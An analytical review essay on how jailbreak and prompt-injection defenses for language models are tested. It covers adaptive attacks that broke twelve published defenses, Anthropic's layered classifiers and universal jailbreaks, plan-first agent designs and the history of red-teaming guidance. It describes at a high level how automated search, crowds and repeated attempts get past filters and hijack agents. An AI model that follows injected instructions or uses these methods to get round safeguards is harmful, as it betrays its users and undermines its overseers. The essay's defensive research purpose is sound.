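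The lower figure may also be wrong. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that three language models used as judges recognized only 6% to 65% of harmful answers. Adding harmless framing around a harmful answer reversed their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful.

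Nguyen and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each harmful request in its unaltered form. The language model judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for 50% of requests. They took this as a sign that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. That may well be true, but a judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless answers would produce about the same figure even if every answer were harmless.

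Other teams have tried to standardize the tests. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) put 13 judges into one package and reported that correcting errors in existing code raised success rates by up to 28%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) specifies the whole process, from experimental design to grading and reporting. Common procedures make results easier to compare, but they can't make an unreliable judge accurate. *JailMeter* (2026) collected its own set of answers and found that only 53% of those flagged by a widely used judge from the HarmBench benchmark were real successes. If that rate held elsewhere, a paper reporting 60 successful attacks would have about 32 real ones.

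Many evaluations still report little besides the attack success rate. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys measured attacks by that rate alone. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking depended on how it measured success.

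## Do language model defenses hold against attackers who adapt?

Most published defenses for language models have failed once attackers adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported attacks on twelve defenses, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The original papers for most of the twelve had reported rates near zero. Anthropic has had better results with layers of classifiers that screen for a few dangerous topics. Some other designs limit what a model can do after it has been manipulated, which blocks certain attacks outright but makes the model less useful.

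### Twelve defenses of four kinds

The team came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, and included Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the audits of image defenses. They chose defenses that relied on different ideas:

- Prompting defenses add instructions. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds an instruction that its designers optimized against known jailbreaks.
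- Training defenses teach the model to resist examples of attacks. The team tested Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Filters are separate classifiers that look for attacks in what the model reads or writes. The four in the study were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defenses set a trap that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads suspect text, and treats failure as a sign of prompt injection. MELON runs each task a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions.

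Nasr and colleagues defined three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the model's output probabilities, and black-box with only its final text. They allowed attackers to know how a defense worked and to use a lot of computing power, because they were testing whether it could be broken at all, not how efficiently.

They used three automated attack methods. The first, which they ran only against RPO, followed gradients. The second trained a language model by trial and error to write better attacks. The third had a language model revise earlier attempts based on their scores, with up to 800 queries per scenario. They also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

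Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the two prompting defenses for prompt injection, but the automated search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. The trained attacker succeeded against RPO 98% of the time.

Defenses based on training did no better. Fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time, and the trained attacker succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues compared this to image classifiers, where training helped only if it generated new attacks throughout.

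Three of the four filters let through at least 90% of attacks when they guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro, and PIGuard let through 71%. MELON failed 76% of the time in one test against a search that used no information about it, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. With Data Sentinel, the attacker could make the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

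The table gives results for two models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses simulated email, calendars and other tools. The fixed attack was AgentDojo's standard template, and the adaptive attack was the automated search. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Gemini tasks completed |
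|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

These results qualify two of the team's claims. The 1% figure came from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which alone already resisted the fixed attack 95% of the time. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference even against the fixed attack.

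Nasr and colleagues also wrote that prompting defenses offered no improvement over an undefended model. But Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a large difference for a test with about 80 scenarios. The researchers expected a bigger search budget to raise the rates on that model but did not test this.

PIGuard was the most resistant defense on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks Gemini completed. A filter set to interfere less with ordinary work might also stop fewer attacks.

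### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

GPT-5 Mini with no added defense resisted every fixed attack in the table, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A designer who tested only with fixed attacks could have added any of these defenses to GPT-5 Mini and reported an attack success rate of zero.

Known attacks are ones that worked on earlier models. Designers often use them, or similar ones, to build and train a defense, so a good score against them may show only that the defense recognizes them. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random. If a filter stops 99 of 100 known attacks, the measured attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the remaining one can use it every time.

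The same problem arises when a test doesn't let the attacker adapt to the model's responses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent over several rounds and changes its approach after each response. When they counted only the first round, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, which makes it very hard to tell a strong defender from a weak one.

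Fixed benchmarks can also make a defended model look less useful than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example from AgentDojo in which the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced its details. The assistant can't complete the task even if it ignores the attack.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

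1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, a defense would have to stop all but about one attempt in 100,000.

Nguyen and colleagues reported that one attack led another by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and the other only one, but trailed by 50 points when both could collect five. The team had also reorganized the first attack's search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

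Attack attempts are often not independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating that input 100 times is no better than trying it once. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose half the harmful requests in a test succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each request, only about 43% of the requests will have succeeded at least once, and more attempts can never raise that share above 50%.

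This kind of variation is common in practice, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts against several well-known models. The simple formula fitted each prompt separately, but the average success rate over all prompts usually rose more slowly:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k⁻ᵇ,

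where k is the number of attempts per prompt, and a and b are constants for each model. If b is 0.5, four times as many attempts halve the left-hand side, so a success rate of 60% rises to 77%, and another fourfold increase raises it to 88%. The rise is slow because a few prompts have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Llama 3 8B was an exception, since the attacks eventually succeeded on every prompt and the average rose faster.

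An average from one attempt per request therefore doesn't determine what a persistent attacker can achieve. Testers need to try each request many times, or at least estimate how much the requests differ.

### Was testing really better a decade earlier?

Nasr and colleagues called adaptive testing of language model defenses "strictly *worse*" than it had been in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. They complained that designers reused old attack prompts or ran general-purpose attacks without adapting them to the defense.

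The record on image defenses doesn't support the claim if "a decade earlier" means 2015. Tramèr and colleagues found almost no adaptive testing even in 2017. It had become common by 2020, so a comparison with 2020 would favour the older field. "Strictly" is also too strong, because the designers of Data Sentinel, one of the twelve defenses, had tried some adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve to cover different ideas, so the results don't show how common poor testing is.

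The claim is more convincing when applied to the available tools. Image researchers had PGD by 2017. Nasr and colleagues considered their own automated attacks less reliable than PGD, and recommended that designers also try to break their defenses by hand.

### People and automated search

People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%. But many people tried each scenario, and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse. The study therefore provides good evidence that a large group can beat one automated run, but little evidence that a typical person can.

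Most individual submissions failed. On one office task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode without a defense, and 0.4% succeeded with the MELON defense. Even at 0.4%, 500 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. MELON did not help on every model. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the success rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it.

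People have no such advantage with images, where the gradient shows how to change thousands of pixel values at once, which nobody could work out by eye. The gradient is much less useful for changing text. Rando and colleagues add that many successful attacks on language models use persuasion, an assumed role or a long conversation, which people understand well but which are hard to express as a quantity for a program to maximize.

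Nasr and colleagues consider images the unusual case. In computer security generally, people find the best attacks with the help of software, except in simple searches such as guessing passwords. People's advantage may shrink as language models get better at planning attacks, since the automated search already relies on a language model.

### What limits a real attacker

Real attackers have less freedom than those in the study. They pay for queries, and a company can limit the number of queries or close their accounts. Suppose a company closes an account after ten suspicious attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. With ten accounts, the chance is back to 63%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

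A query limit would have to be low to stop the automated search. For all but one combination of model and defense on AgentDojo, at least half of the successful searches took 100 queries or fewer. For Gemini with no defense, the median was 13.

Real attackers may also get less feedback than researchers do. In tests of filters, the search received the filter's confidence score, which a company would normally keep secret. Someone who hides instructions in an email usually can't see how the recipient's assistant responds, though they may be able to practise on the same assistant through their own account.

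Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, but they did not consider a day of computing on a cluster of processors a serious barrier. Whether it is one depends on the attacker, since it may deter someone sending spam but not someone trying to build a weapon.

### Anthropic's layered classifiers

Anthropic has tested layered safeguards against attackers seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) assumed that someone without expertise would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions. They therefore tried to stop universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single method that works on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field.

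Their system uses one classifier to check prompts before they reach the model and another to check the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway through if necessary. To train both, the researchers wrote a constitution, a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model generate examples from it.

One test offered up to $15,000 for a method that got a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They knew the system's design and were told which answers counted. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

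The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. The test also revealed a flaw outside the classifiers. For a time, the system kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the second classifier had flagged it.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of defense helped by rerunning a sample of the testers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% of the time on one with it. Adding the first classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the second reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% rate was low partly because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

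Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a method that works on only some of the questions still reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that a complicated process requires every step. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill any gaps from elsewhere, but an expert might need help with only one step.

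A revised system increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The test used prepared attacks, though some were new to the classifiers.

Attackers who could adapt did get past the defense. Anthropic's web page on the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a public trial in February 2025 in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

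Anthropic pointed out that participants had an automatic grader to check their answers, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to see if they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the trial. In normal use, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrain them after a breach.

In the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt, because attacks had exploited the separation between the two. To save computing power, they then added a first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final system, this check is a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal values.

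The table counts attacks that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attacks found | Relative computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single combined classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
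| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage version, there would still have been about a 48% chance that testers found at most one attack in 198,000 attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the earlier pair, the chance would have been about 12%. Both estimates assume that the attempts were independent, but they were not, because the same people made many of them.

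No tester found a universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version, though Cunningham and colleagues reported that doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

Getting past a safeguard can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% when the researchers used one attack on the older classifiers, and to 49% when they used another. They warned that attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

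These tests don't contradict the twelve-defense study. Anthropic's defenses covered only a few subjects, and its tests measured whether one method could get answers to most of a set of questions, while Nasr and colleagues counted success on each request or task. Nasr and colleagues also found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that their own layers overlapped less. The check on internal values and the larger classifier disagreed more often than two ordinary classifiers did, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

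### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Another approach is to limit what can happen after a model mistakes an attacker's instructions for legitimate ones. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is one of a group of designs in which the system plans a task before the model reads any outside material. These designs are meant to stop prompt injection by an attacker who controls that material but not the user's request.

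Suppose a user asks an assistant to list the people attending a meeting. The plan is to open the calendar entry, extract the names and show them. If the entry contains a hidden instruction to send an email, the assistant won't carry it out, because the plan has no such step. This protection doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, so rewording the instruction won't help the attacker. But hidden text could still supply false names, since the plan uses data from the entry.

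Many useful tasks, however, can't be planned in advance. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the next step depends on the email. Nasr and colleagues wrote that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. Five of them had helped develop CaMeL, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

The researchers left CaMeL out of their tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, so the study gives no success rate for it. They recommended testing such designs on tasks where later steps partly depend on what the model reads, so that an attacker would have something to influence.

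## Did the academic testing rules shape how language models are red-teamed?

The academic rules shaped some of the official guidance on red-teaming language models, but red-teaming has older and separate origins. Red-teaming means having people or programs try to make a system fail as an adversary would. AI companies borrowed the term from the military and computer security, and they were red-teaming language models before Mądry joined OpenAI or Carlini joined Anthropic. The clearest documented link is a 2025 US government taxonomy that cites the Berkeley and MIT papers and repeats some of their advice. Other testers now follow similar rules, but they could have learned them from computer security, where people have long assumed that attackers adapt.

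### Researchers who joined AI companies

Several leading researchers behind the image papers have worked for companies that build language models. Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018, after his PhD, and stayed when it merged into Google DeepMind. In *Career Update* (2025), Carlini wrote that he was leaving after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic, where he would continue his research on adversarial machine learning. In 2026 Willison noted reports that Carlini was meeting the US Commerce Department with two Anthropic managers, which suggests that he was still working with the company. The October 2025 study of twelve defenses lists Nasr at OpenAI and Tramèr at ETH Zurich.

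Mądry joined OpenAI in 2023 and set up its Preparedness team, which evaluates whether new models pose catastrophic risks. A year later OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning, which seemed a much less prominent job to Palazzolo (*OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), he left in May 2026 and announced his return in October, while still on leave from his professorship at MIT. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked him back to work on the pace of AI progress and how it should affect the company's strategy.

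These careers show that the companies wanted the researchers, but they are weaker evidence that the companies adopted the researchers' rules. Mądry's Preparedness team assessed what models could do, for example in cyberattacks or biology, which is a different question from whether a defense withstands attack. His new job is about strategy.

The timing also limits what the moves can explain. OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. When Mądry left OpenAI in May 2026, he said he had been there almost three years, so he must have joined after that release. Anthropic held its public trial of layered classifiers in February 2025, the month before Carlini announced his move. Carlini's papers could still have influenced the trial, since Anthropic's researchers could have read them before he joined.

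The rules also spread unevenly after the authors moved. Nasr and colleagues complained that "these important lessons seem to have been overlooked" in work on language models. Their examples of testing with a fixed set of known attacks included 2025 publications by xAI and Meta's Llama team.

### Soldiers, hackers and ordinary users

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Carnegie Mellon, traces red-teaming back hundreds of years to warfare and religious institutions. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union and "blue team" for the side that played the United States. In computer security, red-teamers model an adversary and map the weaknesses it might use, whereas penetration testers actively try to find ways into a system. Some security researchers warned against treating red-teaming as an audit,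 because people then share less about possible weaknesses.

Adaptive testing also has roots in this tradition. According to Nasr and colleagues, a defense in computer security or cryptography counts as robust if the strongest human attackers, with plenty of computing power, can't reliably get past it. Researchers in both fields assume that these attackers know the defense and adjust to it. The 2019 guide to evaluating image defenses drew on the same tradition when it invoked Kerckhoffs' principle. A language model tester who adapts attacks to a defense may therefore have learned this from the image researchers or from the security tradition that those researchers also drew on.

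Ordinary users were a third source. Around the release of GPT-3.5, developers found that adding instructions to a model's prompt could sometimes stop it from leaking information. Attackers quickly learned to cancel those instructions with their own, and people still share new jailbreaks on social media. Image researchers had relied on programs to find attacks, so their experience gave little reason to pay crowds of people to attack a model by hand.

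When academic researchers first turned to language models, they carried over their attack methods more successfully than their testing rules. Nasr and colleagues recall that the field treated the new task like an image problem and tried to repeat the success of gradient attacks. But Zou's automated search for jailbreaks takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one string of 20 tokens. The number of queries required helps explain why designers reused known attacks, though it doesn't make tests based on those attacks more informative.

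### What the early company exercises tested

In their influential 2022 red-teaming work, DeepMind and Anthropic mainly looked for harmful behaviour in a model rather than testing a claim about a defense. Developers can use an incomplete list of failures to fix problems, but not to show that a defense works.

DeepMind used language models to red-team its own language model, Gopher. This approach can produce a great many test questions, but researchers also need a way to identify offensive answers. Feffer and colleagues point out that researchers often train a classifier for this on an existing collection of conversations, so it covers only certain kinds of offensive reply. Asking more questions would not reveal a kind of harm that the classifier can't recognize.

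Anthropic used crowdworkers instead and released all 38,961 of their attacks, which other researchers could use to test other models. The workers had limited time, and some kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get. This is nearly the opposite of an adaptive attack, and it could leave harder subjects untested.

Feffer and colleagues compared these two exercises with four others, which covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, GPT-4, Claude 2 and several models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They found no agreed meaning of red-teaming:

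- Some teams consisted of chosen experts, others of crowdworkers or visitors to an event, and others of language models.
- Some organizations tested once, while others used the first results to decide what to test next.
- Some looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, but more of them looked for "harmful" behaviour in general.
- Only half of the exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found.

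The broad goals conflict most clearly with the academic rule that designers should state a threat model. Developers kept the goals broad because nobody can list in advance every way a chatbot might cause harm, and because they hoped vague instructions would produce varied attacks. With little time available, the instructions did not always have that effect.

The six cases are good evidence that early red-teaming didn't simply continue the academic tests under another name. They are not a representative sample, though, because Feffer and colleagues found them through public reports and companies keep some of their testing private. The cases are also several years old.

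Governments adopted the term "red-teaming" while it was still vague. A 2023 US executive order mentioned it eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which could describe almost any organized test. Feffer and colleagues objected that this definition didn't specify who should do the testing, with what resources, or what should happen to the results. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, but they also thought that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

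In one survey, 98% of respondents at leading AI companies agreed that developers should hire outside red teams before releasing powerful models. This agreement is little evidence of the tests' quality, since both a few afternoons of guessing and months of adaptive attacks could count as red teaming.

### Official guidance from 2025

More precise guidance appeared in 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a taxonomy of attacks and defenses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set out a five-step process in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds on that process.

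The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran its own tests. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, its staff studied prompt injection against agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest. The table compares the five on three of the academic concerns.

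| Source | Attacker | Adaptive testing | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Classified by goals, abilities and knowledge | Designers should try to break their own defenses | Suggests limiting users' queries |
| UK AISI | Developers should name the attackers they have in mind | Red-teaming and automated attacks, alongside fixed tests | Regular reassessment after release |
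| Clymer and colleagues | A novice with less than $30,000 | The red team may submit any input | Counts the total time spent |
| CAISI, first study | Someone who plants instructions in material an agent reads | Attacks developed for the model | 25 tries per attack |
| CAISI, contest | The same | People compete to find new attacks | More than 250,000 in total |

Vassilev and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of academic influence. They describe the Carlini–Wagner attacks and PGD, then cite the study of ten detectors, the 2018 audit and the attacks on thirteen defenses as reasons to distrust new defenses. They say that "new mitigations should be tested adversarially", including by their designers, and that designers often skip this because it is difficult and slow. One of the six authors, Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, had also helped write the study of what real attackers do. But NIST offers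 the taxonomy as voluntary guidance, so it doesn't show that any company tests its models this way.

UK AISI instead attributes its principles to its experience of testing models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its discussions with developers. In the abstract of *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, it adds that clear problem statements and evaluations have driven progress in many parts of machine learning. That general lesson could come from ordinary benchmarks as easily as from research on adversarial examples.

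The institute also accepts tests on existing datasets as evidence, alongside red-teaming and automated attacks. Under the academic rules, these fixed tests would not be enough on their own. To reduce developers' bias toward their own safeguards, the institute wants outside organizations to gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's. Academic designers usually had no such check until after publication, when someone else might attack their defense.

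These official sources are not independent. Xander Davies of the UK institute co-wrote both the NIST taxonomy and the example safety case, and the institute's red-teamers helped CAISI develop its attacks. If several sources recommend the same thing, that may reflect a few people's views rather than wide agreement.

### Measuring an attack by the time it takes

A limit on the change to an input has no obvious equivalent for language models, so Clymer and colleagues measured an attacker's effort in time. They described a hypothetical developer who wants to show that safeguards keep the risk of large-scale harm below a stated level. The procedure starts with three steps:

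1. Experts in the danger concerned write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Each member of a red team tries to get useful answers and records how long it takes. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.
3. The developer adds time for safeguards that are easier to test separately, such as closing a user's account, and extends the results to longer attacks.

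The developer then compares this effort with what the attacker would gain. Suppose an unguarded assistant would save a novice 100 hours of work on a harmful project. The red team needs 80 hours to get the answers and triggers six account closures, each of which would add ten hours to a novice's work. The total is 140 hours, so the novice would do better without the assistant. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that takes five hours and triggers no closures, the assistant would save the novice 95 hours.

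For this reason, Clymer and colleagues wanted the red team to keep searching for jailbreaks after release, including on social media and black markets. In their example, the developer also pays for reported jailbreaks, retrains the safeguards every 24 hours and can restrict access if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In an academic audit, researchers normally attack a fixed defense, and the defender does not respond. The developer in this example can respond, so a successful attack need not refute the safety claim if the developer fixes the weakness soon enough.

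The approach makes the result relevant to a decision about release, but it relies on assumptions that an image test doesn't need. The red team must be more competent on average than the novices it represents, and the model must behave in the test as it will in use. The developer also has to estimate how much time novices would spend on causing harm. If any of these is poorly estimated, the result is unreliable even when the number of hours is precise.

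The whole argument is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This format originated separately from the academic testing rules, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. The paper distinguishes a case based on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from one based on safeguards that control those abilities. Only the second needs evidence that the safeguards withstand attack, and the academic rules are relevant to that evidence.

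### How CAISI tested agents

CAISI began with the AgentDojo benchmark, which researchers at ETH Zurich had built. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks better than its predecessor. With the UK institute, it developed new attacks against the model on a random selection of office tasks, then tested them on tasks that had been set aside. The strongest known attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated banking, travel and messaging environments.

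The test is strong evidence that a good score against old attacks can be misleading. The results on the tasks that were set aside show that the attacks were not merely fitted to particular examples, and the results in the other environments suggest that an attacker wouldn't need to know exactly what the agent was doing.

The staff then tried attacks for five harmful purposes 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen close to 100%, so the attacks must have differed in difficulty or often given the same result when repeated. CAISI recommended also reporting the success rate for each purpose, since an average gives the same weight to a harmless email to a stranger and the theft of a user's files.

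In the later contest, which the company Gray Swan hosted, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model. One success is easy to reach with about 19,000 attempts per model, since even an attack method that worked once in 10,000 independent tries would have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. The differences between models are more informative. CAISI reported that the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models and did not consistently follow their general ability.

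Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but not the other way round. A developer who tests a robust model with attacks copied from less robust models will therefore probably overestimate its security.

### Which rules carried over?

Of the academic rules, testers have most clearly adopted the one on adaptive attacks, at least in official guidance and the government tests. They also now describe attackers more precisely than the early company exercises did. Academic red-teaming doesn't always meet that standard. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Knight, Kritz and colleagues (2025) complained that the many conference papers on red-teaming gave too little priority to what real attackers might do. The Scale AI team recognized the academic connection, placing this work between adversarial machine learning and AI safety. Their complaint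 resembles the one Gilmer and colleagues made about image research in 2018.

Testers have adopted the rule on releasing code and models much less than the other rules. The UK institute accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some parties, and Anthropic did not publish the harmful answers that experts found when they tested Claude 2 for national security risks. Some of this secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak can help someone cause harm in a way that an altered picture of a cat can't. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding the kind of coding error that made some image defenses look strong. CAISI took a middle course by publishing its improvements to AgentDojo.

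The rule that attackers should know the whole defense has carried over only in part. The participants in Anthropic's first test of its classifiers knew the system's design, while Clymer and colleagues asked only that a red team have at least the resources and access of the novices it represents. For a company that sells access to a secret model, a test that meets only that requirement may represent likely attackers better than a white-box test, but it gives less assurance if the weights leak or someone learns how the safeguards work.

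The academic papers are a documented source for the NIST taxonomy, and CAISI's tests relied directly on a university benchmark. The papers plausibly also influenced CAISI's use of adaptive and repeated attacks, but this is unproven. CAISI's staff said they adapted attacks because real attackers look for each new system's particular weaknesses, and repeated them because a model can answer the same request differently each time. They could have reached both conclusions without reading the research on image classifiers. They also described agent hijacking as a new form of an old computer security problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

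Computer security has influenced the defenses as well. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) says that some organizations protect agents by giving them only the access they need and by not trusting any part of a system automatically. Both principles come from cybersecurity.
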